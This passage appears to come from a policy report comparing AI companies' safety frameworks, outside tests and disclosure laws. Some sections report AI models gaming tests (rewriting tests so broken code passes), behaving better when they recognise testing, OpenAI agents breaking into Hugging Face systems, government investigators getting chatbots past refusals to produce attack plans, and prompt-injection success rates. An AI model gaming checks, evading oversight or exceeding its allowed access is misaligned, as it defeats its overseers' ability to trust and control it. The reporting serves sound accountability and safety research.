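The parliamentarians therefore had the better definition, but their accusation that Google broke its promise was weaker, because the Seoul text set no deadline for publishing a report on each model. Google could argue that it had tested the model before release and published the results within a reasonable time. Critics could reply that a safety report is most useful when people start using a model, and that five weeks is a long time to wait for the full version.

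### Why Google's promise was easier to check

The dates on which Google released the model and published the card were public, and Google did not dispute them. Once both sides had stated what they meant by deployment, a reader could work out the delay under either definition. An agreed definition would not have been enough to check OpenAI's pledge, because only the company had the figures. The best evidence about the pledge therefore came from former employees and anonymous sources, who could describe refused requests but couldn't show the figures.

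The senators got more from their letter to OpenAI than the parliamentarians got from theirs to Google, though not on compute. OpenAI said in writing that it would not enforce most of its non-disparagement agreements, which former employees could quote if the company tried to enforce one. OpenAI had already announced much of this in May. On the 20% pledge, the senators learned mainly that OpenAI now interpreted it more broadly. The parliamentarians received a general assurance through a journalist and none of the specific commitments they had asked for. Google had published the fuller card four months before their letter, so the letter did not prompt it.

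Both groups could have asked narrower questions. The senators could have quoted the 2023 wording in full and asked what percentage of that amount OpenAI had used by a given date. The parliamentarians did ask for dates, but they also accused Google of breaking its commitments, and Google could respond to the accusation without giving any dates.

### What the companies disclose now

OpenAI does not appear to have published how much of the promised compute it has used. According to Tech Brew, Altman told the New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". That promise would be even harder to check than the original. Anthropic's 6% figure, though limited, shows that a company can publish such a number. OpenAI's four-year period has not ended, so legislators can still ask how much of the promised fifth remains.

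Google now publishes model cards for its main Gemini models, and the dispute is now about what the cards contain. For example, the summary for Gemini 3.1 Pro left out late changes to the model. Gemini 3.0 Pro, which Google called its last new flagship, had a fuller report. The label "flagship" raises much the same problem as "experimental" did in 2025, because Google decides which models get the label and therefore which get a full report.

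## The safety frameworks promised in Seoul and how they were graded and changed

On May 21, 2024, the governments of the UK and South Korea announced that 16 companies had signed the Seoul commitments, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next AI summit, which France hosted in February 2025. British parliamentarians later cited the commitments against Google over Gemini 2.5 Pro. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has an unofficial copy of the full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

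In its framework, a company had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless reduced. It also had to explain how it chose the thresholds, give examples of intolerable situations and describe what it would do if a model reached a threshold. Under the strictest clause, signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot bring its risks below the thresholds.

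The companies set their own thresholds, consulting their governments "as appropriate", and can base them on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk or the safeguards in place. They can also change their approach later. But they agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, and they promised to publicly explain any changes and the reasons for them. A reader can check a framework against both conditions without inside information.

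### Who published a framework

More companies signed later, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* now lists 20. Twelve of them have published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, before the summit. Most of the others seem to have met the deadline or come close, since a March 2025 comparison (METR, 2025) already covered Nvidia, Cohere, xAI and Magic.

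xAI had only a draft by the deadline and published its final version in August 2025. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that the draft contained specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed from the final version. In July, between the two versions, xAI released its Grok 4 model, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. The company may have decided that the draft thresholds were too low to indicate real danger. But it gave no clear explanation, and the timing looks bad, because keeping the thresholds would have meant applying them to a model already on sale.

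Six signatories had published nothing when METR last updated its list: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Z.ai to publish frameworks. Both were among the first 16 signatories, so they have broken this part of the promise. DeepSeek and Alibaba have no frameworks either, but they never signed.

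### Following one threshold through a framework

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, has a threshold for AI that can automate research and development. For now, Anthropic applies it only to research on AI. The worry is that AI systems could improve their successors so quickly that every other danger arrives before anyone is ready.

A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. It also crosses the threshold if AI progress runs at double its normal pace, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, in a way that seems likely to speed up progress even more.

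Anthropic gives an example to explain what it means by "double." Suppose that in a normal year, developers triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their algorithms. Together, this multiplies the effective scale of AI training by 9. Two such years multiply it by 81 (9 × 9), so the pace has doubled if one year brings an 81-fold increase. Doubling each researcher's output would not necessarily double the pace, because twice as much research does not always produce twice as much progress.

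No single test determines whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet say in much detail which evaluations will settle the question, so its staff have to weigh the evidence and argue for a conclusion. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier, lower threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling out even this had become harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The current policy does not include the lower threshold. It has a separate entry for models that have wide access inside a company and could plausibly sabotage its work, and Anthropic promises to report on that risk regularly.

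Anthropic's chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust must approve a risk report only if the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already create much of the danger.

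Anthropic lists two sets of safeguards for this threshold. The first is its own plan, which includes ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development work, systematic tests of whether Claude has dangerous tendencies, and a risk report that at least one independent outsider will review. The second is a set of much stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to meet alone. For example, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that neither a state-backed team of hackers nor its own chief executive could use the model to cause a catastrophe.

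Whether Anthropic has to stop therefore depends largely on its competitors. The table shows what Anthropic has promised to do once it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the threshold.

| Situation | What Anthropic has promised |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
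| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safeguards | Match or exceed those safeguards, and delay until it does |
| A competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards | No promise to delay, though it "would strongly consider" a pause |
| Anthropic cannot tell which situation it is in | Use its best judgment |

Anthropic has made no firm promise for the third situation, which worries people most. The first situation is also narrower than it looks. AI companies keep their unreleased models secret, so Anthropic would rarely have "clear evidence" that nobody else was close.

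### How outsiders graded the frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares frameworks without scoring them, so it is useful for learning what a company has written but not for judging whether the framework is any good. It identifies nine features that many of the frameworks share, including arrangements for oversight and for updating the policy. It also describes large differences. Nvidia and Cohere emphasise risks in particular areas of use instead of concentrating on catastrophes, while xAI and Magic rely more than most on numerical test scores.

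Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, tried to answer that question. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored all 12 published frameworks on each one from 0% to 100%. A bare mention earned 10%, and a reasonable description with important gaps earned 50%. Commitments worded "we will" scored higher than those worded "we may consider". One researcher first scored most of the criteria and a second scored the rest, then two others reviewed every score. The study therefore has no measure of agreement between independent scorers, unlike Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments. But the team published a quotation and its reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so a company or reader can dispute any of them.

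The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance (who makes decisions and who checks them). The table gives the results for the five companies the researchers considered closest to the frontier.

| Company | Overall | Finding risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
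| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best clause from any company on each criterion | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

As the last row shows, a company that copied the best existing clause on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Most companies could therefore do much better without inventing anything, especially on governance, where they can borrow practices from banks and power stations. For risk analysis, copying the best clauses would score only 39%, probably because nobody yet knows how to do some of it well.

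No company scored above 10% for having a process to discover new kinds of risk. Companies also did badly at stating how much risk they would accept. xAI specified harms such as more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from misuse, but no company combined the severity of a harm with the probability it would tolerate. The median score for measures against losing control of an AI system was 6%. Most companies described research they hoped to do without saying what they would do if it failed.

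All 12 companies scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators publish without interference. Anthropic would probably score higher now. The researchers graded its 2025 policy, and in its current policy the company promises not to restrict what external reviewers publish about its risk reports, except to protect confidential information.

Like the White House scores, these scores depend on what companies wrote, so a company could earn points for promising an audit and then hire an incompetent auditor. A company far from the frontier can also make ambitious promises easily because it is unlikely to have to keep them soon. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%, a conflict of interest that the researchers disclose.

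The scores are too coarse to distinguish some very different promises. On commitments to halt development, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI all received the highest score given, 50%. Yet OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" at its critical threshold, while xAI had written only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" in some circumstances. The panel of reviewers who grade companies for the Future of Life Institute's report card agrees with Stelling and colleagues in putting Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but the two rankings differ in the middle. The panel put Google DeepMind's framework slightly ahead of Meta's, whereas Stelling and colleagues marked Google DeepMind down for vague wording.

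### How the pause pledges changed

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed in the first version of its policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level. In May 2025, the opening page of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

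As Stelling and colleagues point out, that promise already had an exception that let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a rival developed a dangerous model without equivalent protection. Anthropic went much further in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. It moved the strict standards into its recommendations for the industry, and now writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also replaced the general pledge with the narrower promises about competitors.

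OpenAI had loosened its pledge earlier, in April 2025. It had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk, but Fortune (2025) reported that it could now release "high risk" models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. It would even consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, which was a large exception to its promise to halt development at the critical threshold.

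In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI presented the update as an improvement. It argued that safety would increasingly depend on real-world safeguards as models became more capable, and said it had strengthened its requirements for those safeguards. This is a reasonable argument for releasing a high-risk model with good protection, but it doesn't justify releasing a critical-risk model because another developer has released one.

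OpenAI is rewriting the framework again. It announced this in August 2026, when it also said that its Astra model, then unreleased, might have reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Rewriting the rules just as a model approaches the strictest threshold invites suspicion, but The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. The text of the new framework will show whether OpenAI has kept the promise to halt.

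Google DeepMind and xAI made smaller changes that add up. The table shows some of the wording that Stelling and colleagues compared.

| Company and subject | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, updating its argument that a model is safe | It "will be updated" through red-teaming and new threat models | It "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind, AI that speeds up AI research | Substantial acceleration, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024 | Substantial acceleration compared with "historical rates" |
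| Google DeepMind, who oversees decisions | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |
| xAI, outside testing of safeguards | A commitment to testing by external red teams | xAI "may" give vetted outsiders unredacted versions of its publications |
| xAI, notifying law enforcement | A commitment to do so "immediately" | "we may notify" |

Google DeepMind also added a provision that lets it consider competitors when deciding whether a model's extra risk is acceptable. These edits make it harder to tell when a model has reached a threshold, who has to act and what counts as acceptable. None of them openly cancels a pause pledge, but an outsider would struggle to show that the company should have paused.

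Meta's 2025 pledge to stop development depended on competitors from the start, because it covered a model that "would uniquely enable" one of the dangerous scenarios Meta described. If a rival had already released a model that could help someone carry out the same attack, Meta's model might not trigger the pledge. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers say Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since weakened or cancelled pledges to pause unilaterally, but they credit Meta's newer framework with more detail on threats.

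### Whether competition justifies the changes

Anthropic gives the fullest defence, arguing that the danger to society depends on what all developers do, so a pause by one careful company could make things worse. Companies with weaker safeguards would overtake it, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry association, similarly argues that fixed thresholds can put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with less protection.

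This argument is plausible, but it depends on the pausing company being safer than the ones that overtake it, and every company can believe this about itself. Stelling and colleagues describe another problem. If each company judges its risk by comparison with the others, one company's lower standards make everyone else's look better. Three companies could all weaken their safeguards this way, and each could truthfully claim to have added only a little to the existing danger.

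Anthropic gave up the general pledge before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind, and acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". The company would say that changing a rule calmly in advance is better than breaking it in a crisis. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers wanted Anthropic to restore the pledge, and accused the industry of moving the goalposts.

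The critics are right that a promise the company can rewrite at any time is weak protection when keeping it would be expensive. Anthropic provided a small example in October 2024, when it disclosed that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days after the three-month deadline in its policy. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the short deadline had encouraged rushed tests. Anthropic had also failed to design some tests to establish a safety margin that its policy required, and it replaced that requirement with a more general one. Its explanations make sense, and outsiders might never have learned of either lapse if Anthropic had not disclosed them. But a company that relaxes its rules after failing to meet them could do the same with a much more important rule.

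A revisable promise still has some value, because a company that wants to abandon it has to do so in public. In place of its old pledge, Anthropic now has to publish a risk report every three to six months and admit when its models pose a serious danger, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If it uses competition to justify going ahead, it must explain how its safeguards compare with its rivals' and what it has done to persuade governments to act. These duties make its reasoning easier to criticise, but they don't oblige it to stop.

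The new policy is harder to reconcile with what Anthropic signed in Seoul. The promise not to develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks contains no exception for competition. Anthropic could reply that companies choose their own thresholds and that its strict standards are now only recommendations. But if a company can avoid the promise by relabelling its thresholds, the promise hardly constrains it. Anthropic was more open about its changes than Google DeepMind and xAI. It explained its reasons at length, as the Seoul text requires, while Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the other two companies' changes.

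In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, all of this support is conditional on several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone can verify.

### How to find changes in a framework

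Anthropic's changes are the easiest to trace. The company keeps all versions of its policy on one web page with dated explanations, and for four of the updates it provides a redline, a copy that marks additions and deletions. It provides no redline for version 3.0, the most important change, which the changelog covers in two sentences with a link to a separate explanation.

Even a good changelog is the company's description of its own edits, so it is worth comparing the texts themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic revised its definition of the threshold for automated research. On its web page it wrote that the update did not significantly change the substance of the policy, but in the changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the definition. In July it revised the definition again, clarifying a point that a reader of the April version could easily get wrong. A model would not cross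 the threshold by doubling the pace of progress if AI tools were only making up for a slowdown elsewhere. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its usual speed without AI, and AI research brought it back to normal, that would not count as doubling.

If a company has no public version history, readers need an old copy of its framework to see what changed. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine may have one, and researchers often save their own copies. The most revealing edits are often short. "Will" may have become "may", a number may have disappeared, or a vague phrase may have replaced the name of a committee. Readers can also search for words such as "competitor" and "marginal", which often introduce exceptions based on what rivals do. They can then compare the date of the change with the company's model releases. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 between its draft and its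 final framework.

The reader also has to find the right document. OpenAI now has a Frontier Governance Framework as well as its Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, partly because new laws require such documents. A clause missing from one of a company's frameworks may be in the other. Archived copies can also be out of date. AGORA collected its copy of the Seoul commitments in September 2024, but the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page shows that officials added more signatories in February 2025.

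Automatic trackers can save time, but they produce false alarms. In September 2026 ConductAtlas (2026), a service that monitors companies' policies, reported that OpenAI had changed its Frontier Governance Framework and removed a reference to the Hugging Face incident. The tracker had only detected new links in the web page's navigation, but its report made it sound as if OpenAI had deleted an embarrassing passage from its safety rules.

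## Tests of released models that do not rely on company statements

Anyone with an account can test how a company's released models behave, whereas a safety framework describes what the company intends to do. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, tried to get attack plans out of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the developers, and succeeded with all four. GAO published the results on November 18 in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*.

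### How the GAO tested four chatbots

Democratic Senator Maggie Hassan asked the GAO to describe how people could misuse commercial AI tools to threaten national security and the economy. According to MeriTalk, the GAO used survey and web traffic data to choose four widely used platforms. It randomly assigned two to a scenario in which an explosive device causes mass casualties, and the other two to an attack on the electrical grid. Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* reports that the investigators posed as ordinary users. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* lists the versions they tested as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash.

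The tests triggered safeguards on all four platforms, including refusals, removal of information and account suspensions. The investigators still obtained usable information from each platform in under 12 hours of testing. The GAO withheld the prompts and methods and did not reveal which platform produced which plan.

The investigators assembled the plans from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience. They checked the plans through research, site visits and conversations with experts, including a bomb squad commander, and concluded that they were largely viable. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports mistakes such as inaccurate maps and a proposed date that did not match the intended event. The GAO modified some checks for safety and did not test every instruction. It did not claim that a real attack would succeed.

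Hassan said that a terrorist could "in less than 12 hours walk away with a concrete playbook". This goes further than the evidence, because the investigators also used their own knowledge and the GAO said the time could vary with the user's experience. Cybernews wrote that the chatbots did in hours what would normally take weeks or months, but the GAO did not measure how long the same work takes without AI.

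The narrower finding, that the safeguards can fail, is solid because one successful attempt is enough to show it. One attempt per platform is too few to estimate how often they fail. The GAO had already written in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) that no generative AI system was immune to misuse, even with safeguards.

All four platforms failed, so readers can apply the main finding to each company by name, but they can't tell which companies the other details describe. One company suspended an investigator's account only after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and the GAO could not tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors.

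### How the companies replied

All four companies sent written comments, which the GAO included in its report. The table shows the main objections and the GAO's answers.

| Objection | The GAO's answer |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: the tests captured one point in time, were too few for statistical significance and did not support comparisons among platforms | Agreed |
| Anthropic: without a comparison group, the tests could not show what AI added to ordinary internet searches | Agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said that measuring any speed advantage was outside the investigation's scope |
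| OpenAI: the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from the investigators' own material | Pointed to its description of its methods, and said that ChatGPT ultimately provided information usable in an attack |

Anthropic's second objection concerns uplift, the extra ability someone gains from using AI. Measuring it would require at least two groups attempting the same task, one with a chatbot and one without. Anthropic is right that the GAO cannot say how much more dangerous these products make an attacker. But if a company says its model refuses to help plan attacks, an answer that helps is a failure, even if the same information is available elsewhere.

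OpenAI's objection is harder to judge from outside because the public cannot see the prompts. OpenAI acknowledged that three of ChatGPT's responses fell short of its policies, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. The company had reviewed 325 responses, so if those three were the only failures it found, the failure rate was below 1%. Even a rate that low is not very reassuring, since someone planning an attack can ignore the refusals.

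Kevin Walsh, who directs IT and cybersecurity audits at the GAO, described a similar disagreement with a company he did not name. The company told the GAO that about a third of more than 300 prompts led to harmless answers, a third to refusals and a third to something safer. By that count, almost none of the answers were harmful, so the company and the GAO probably disagreed about which answers were harmful.

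All four companies also said that their products had improved since the tests. OpenAI offered the most evidence. It reran the old requests on GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, which generally refused more of them and rejected the prompts behind the three bad responses. This check is useful but weak, because OpenAI ran it itself and a real attacker who met a refusal could try something else. Newer models may well be safer, but the GAO did not verify that claim.

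SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) said that it moderates different kinds of account differently, and that the GAO had used paid American accounts, which the company described as lower risk than free or foreign ones. But someone planning an attack in the United States might well have a paid American account, even if such accounts are lower risk on average. Google cited its policy against dangerous uses and said it expects users to follow it, but that expectation doesn't protect against users who ignore the policy.

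Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* reports that Anthropic asked for more details so that it could reproduce the results and possibly strengthen its safeguards. The GAO made no recommendations because it was reviewing private products rather than a government agency. Hassan plans to hold a hearing on AI safety in the new Congress.

### Two public trackers

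The GAO's results were about six months old when it published them, and OpenAI had released a new family of models by then. A tracker that repeats standard tests can keep up with new models better, and two companies launched one in December 2026.

Gray Swan, a startup that tests and protects AI systems, runs the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 benchmarks. One measures cheating, or reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. For example, a model asked to fix a program might rewrite the tests so that the broken program passes. Another covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. The table shows some of the results that iAfrica reports.

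| Hazard | Some of the lowest rates | Some of the highest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating, across 25 scenarios | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%; Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 4.1% | Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%; Grok 4.7 50.9% |
| Obeying hidden instructions, within 15 attacks | Gemini 4 Argon 2.3%; Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% | Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% |

The second row gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to work, 94.3% would correspond to about a 17% chance of success per attempt, and 2.3% to about one success in 650 attempts.

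Google's models come first on one hazard and last on the other, so neither row is a sound ranking of companies by safety. The rows also cover different Google models. Flash is Google's faster and cheaper line, while Argon is its frontier model.

CyberScoop reports that every model the UK AI Security Institute tested for cheating attempted it, including several from OpenAI and Anthropic. This can be consistent with the low cheating rates for the two companies, because a model that cheats once in a hundred tasks would fit both findings. The institute also tested older models. However, the low rates could understate cheating in ordinary use, because models may recognise when someone is testing them, as Anthropic told investors, and behave better.

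The other tracker is the Safety Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) explains that the index measures how reliably a model refuses harmful requests while still answering similar harmless ones. The score gives refusals more weight, but a model that refused everything would lose points for not answering the harmless requests. The index combines four public sets of tests with one that Artificial Analysis developed to see whether refusals hold up against common ways of getting round them.

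For now, the index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as child abuse and weapons of mass destruction. It leaves out manipulation and bias, where Artificial Analysis considers the right response a matter of judgment, and privacy, which depends heavily on context. Gray Swan tests for some of the omitted harms, including "dark patterns" (designs that manipulate users).

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, which may include filters that block dangerous answers. It runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own machines without such filters. This realistically simulates an attacker, who is unlikely to install a filter. But a low score for an open-weight model doesn't show that a product combining it with good filters is unsafe. Mistral raised a similar objection to the Future of Life Institute's index.

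### Who pays and who chooses the tests

The GAO sells nothing to AI companies and chose its own scenarios. But it set out to find examples of harm because it was answering a question about misuse from Senator Hassan, who wants Congress to legislate. That is a reason to be careful with her summary of the results, but a much weaker reason to doubt the results themselves, since the GAO accepted several objections to its study.

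Gray Swan has closer ties to the companies it tests. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, according to *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* in a Bosnian edition of Forbes. It also sells software that blocks attacks on AI models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models are vulnerable. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, UA.News reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.

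The most serious conflict of interest involves Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist. OpenAI appointed him to its board and its Safety and Security Committee in August 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). He still chaired the committee in September 2026, according to Сизов (2026), and no later report suggests he has left. The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and makes the final decision on whether OpenAI releases a new model.

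Gray Swan, the company Kolter co-founded, published a test in which an OpenAI model came first, when he probably still held a senior role at OpenAI. Gray Swan also appears in the system card for GPT-5, which means it tested a model for OpenAI while he sat on the committee that oversees releases. iAfrica quotes him on the tracker without mentioning his position at OpenAI.

This doesn't show that Gray Swan favoured OpenAI. Google's models did best on prompt injection, and Google DeepMind and xAI did very badly on cheating although both are customers. Nvidia developed 12 new safety benchmarks with Gray Swan, yet one of its models had the worst prompt-injection result. Still, a conflict could affect subtler choices, such as which scenarios count as cheating. A repeat of the cheating test by someone with no ties to OpenAI would be the best reassurance. Gray Swan could also keep Kolter out of any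 decision about testing or scoring OpenAI's models. The OpenAI Foundation announced a similar arrangement for another board member, Paul Christiano, who will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations in his role as a senior technical adviser.

Artificial Analysis has a different problem, because the industry helped decide what its index measures. It developed the list of risks behind the index with Nvidia and Microsoft, and industry partners identified the harms that concerned them most. Several other supporters, including AI21 and Naver, also build models. The industry's help probably made the list more relevant to businesses that buy AI, but it gave model makers some influence over which failures the index counts. Gray Swan is another supporter, so the two trackers are not entirely independent of each other.

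### Which company claims these tests can check

Outside tests are best at checking whether a safeguard that a company describes works in a product on sale. Under OpenAI's published rules, for example, its models should refuse to help when the context shows illicit intent, but the GAO found that ChatGPT did not always do so. Anthropic makes a more modest claim. It told the GAO that it assumes "any single protection can be defeated" and therefore uses several layers of protection. Getting past the model's refusals does not disprove this, because a later layer might still catch the user. To test that, the GAO would have to show what Claude's other layers did and when.

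A good result is harder to interpret than a bad one. A model might refuse every harmful request in a fixed set of tests and still comply with one after a person spends hours trying to get it to. Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, which fits the GAO's experience. Companies can also train their models on public tests, so a rising score may partly reflect that training.

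These tests don't cover models that a company uses only internally, and they don't measure how well it protects its model weights from theft. Checking either would require access that only the company can give, such as OpenAI began giving outside assessors in November 2026.

Tests of released models also can't show how a company decides what to release. Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that people should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". That standard is sensible for refusals and cheating, which anyone can test. It is much harder to apply to the committee he was joining, because a model the committee approved after careful argument could behave exactly like one it approved without discussion. Nathan Calvin of the policy nonprofit Encode told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's commitments about the committee could matter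 a great deal if board members took them seriously, but "could just be the words on paper".

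## Disclosure required by law in California and the European Union

California's SB 53 began requiring the largest AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework in January 2026. That August, the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to demand information from AI developers and fine them. In both places, officials receive much more information than the public does.

### Who SB 53 covers

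California's SB 53 applies to any company that has trained or started training a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, later fine-tuning and other material changes count towards the total. As a rough guide, 10,000 chips that each performed a quadrillion operations a second would take almost four months to reach it. The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

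SB 53 deals only with catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. A plan for an ordinary bomb is outside this definition, however many people the bomb could kill, so the explosives plans that the GAO got from chatbots would probably not count. The law also excludes information available elsewhere in much the same form.

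### What companies publish and what only the state sees

A large developer's framework must describe its approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risk that a model used internally will get around human oversight. The law doesn't set the thresholds or a minimum standard for the safeguards, so a company with a weak framework can comply by following it.

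| Document | Who must produce it | Deadline | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Review at least once a year; publish material changes, with a justification, within 30 days | Everyone |
| Transparency report with basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses | All frontier developers | No later than release | Everyone |
| Summaries, in the same report, of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Large developers | No later than release | Everyone |
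| Summary of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the company sets | The state |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The state, or another suitable authority in the 24-hour case |

Under SB 53, a system card with the required facts counts as a transparency report. The law's deadline would probably have settled the argument over Google's late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A company deploys a model under SB 53 when it makes the model available to a third party, unless it does so mainly to develop or evaluate the model. Google could have claimed that exception for its "experimental" release, but not very convincingly.

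A company doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a model it never releases outside the company. Summaries of the risks from internal use go to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the state's public records law does not apply to them.

The duty to report incidents is narrow, because three of the four kinds of reportable incident involve actual death, injury or catastrophic harm. The theft of a company's model weights, for example, would not qualify if nobody got hurt. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If a model broke into another company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, its developer might therefore not have to report it under this law.

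From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with anonymised totals. Because there are so few large developers, the office may have to leave out a lot to keep the companies anonymous.

A large developer that breaks these rules, or its own framework, can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. According to thezvi, Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The ban on false statements also applies to smaller frontier developers, but the penalty clause names only large ones.

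### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that this was the first model OpenAI would treat as "High" in cybersecurity, the lower of the two danger levels in its Preparedness Framework. The company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out.

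A High rating in cybersecurity triggers several safeguards under OpenAI's framework. The disputed clause covers models that OpenAI uses internally on a large scale. Its safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their work. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards and argued that this broke the law, because SB 53 requires companies to follow their frameworks.

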